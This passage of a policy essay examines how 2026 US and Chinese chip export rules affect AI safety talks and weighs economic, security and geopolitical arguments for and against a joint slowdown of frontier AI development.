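Both governments were also tightening their export rules that autumn. China published its draft catalogue of controlled AI technology in October, and the American rule on renting chips appeared in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The same officials worked on the AI dialogue and the export rules. Bessent, who leads American relations with China, helped create the dialogue, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule.

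Export rules hinder talks mainly by damaging trust. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A chip rule issued just before a summit gives them more reason to think so. They may also conclude that a joint limit on training would preserve an American lead that the chip rules helped create. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week.

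Export rules could help in other ways. If chip limits keep Chinese developers further behind, American companies lose less by slowing down. Rules that make companies report their chips' locations also produce some of the records that a compute limit would need. China's registration of technology exports could show its officials which models its companies plan to publish. The United States could also offer to relax a rule in exchange for a limit that it could verify. There is little sign of such an offer so far, and Bessent spoke in November of tightening access further.

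The new rules didn't stop the leaders from meeting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing has an incentive to stay close to Trump to keep the controls from getting worse. That may keep the two countries talking, but it is a weak basis for a binding limit. The incident channel should survive the dispute more easily, because both countries benefit from early warnings regardless of which is ahead.

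### The case against slowing down

Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, he told other leaders that his government would not allow any global regulation that might control or hold back AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

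Part of his case is economic. He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not to rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A slowdown could also delay cures. Amodei himself writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of a one-year slowdown.

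Bessent added a security argument, telling CNBC that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that America's best defence was for its laboratories to stay at the frontier. On this view, if America slowed down, attackers' tools would keep improving while defenders' tools became outdated. A pause that China ignored could also leave an authoritarian government with the world's strongest AI.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, questioned whether an industry-wide slowdown was necessary. In September, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If companies hold back unsafe products anyway, a joint slowdown would also delay the safe ones. Two weeks later, he welcomed the accord's controls and audits as a significant positive step.

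Zuckerberg's argument works when the company responsible for a harm also suffers from it, as the summer's pauses showed. It works less well when the harm falls on outsiders, or when a company thinks it will fail unless it releases first. One careless developer may be enough to cause the damage, however responsibly Meta behaves.

The reply to Bessent is that defenders lack time more than they lack models. Project Glasswing's partners and Anthropic's own scans found flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them. Stronger models will find more flaws and turn them into attacks faster. Slowing frontier development would give hospitals and volunteer maintainers more time to install fixes, but only if the models attackers use also improved more slowly.

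China is the strongest reason for American caution. Chinese commentators have the opposite fear. Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Their fear has some basis, because Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the democracies, and he wants tighter limits on chips and distillation to prevent that.

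His plan needs such limits, or Chinese participation, because the American lead is short. Suppose the United States is four months ahead and halves its rate of progress while China continues at full speed. China catches up after eight months, by which time the slowdown has delayed American progress by four months. A gentler slowdown could last longer before China caught up, but the delay would still be four months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is three to six times as much. Chinese laboratories might also slow down if they had fewer American models to learn from, but they would have to slow down a great deal to make a delay of that length possible.
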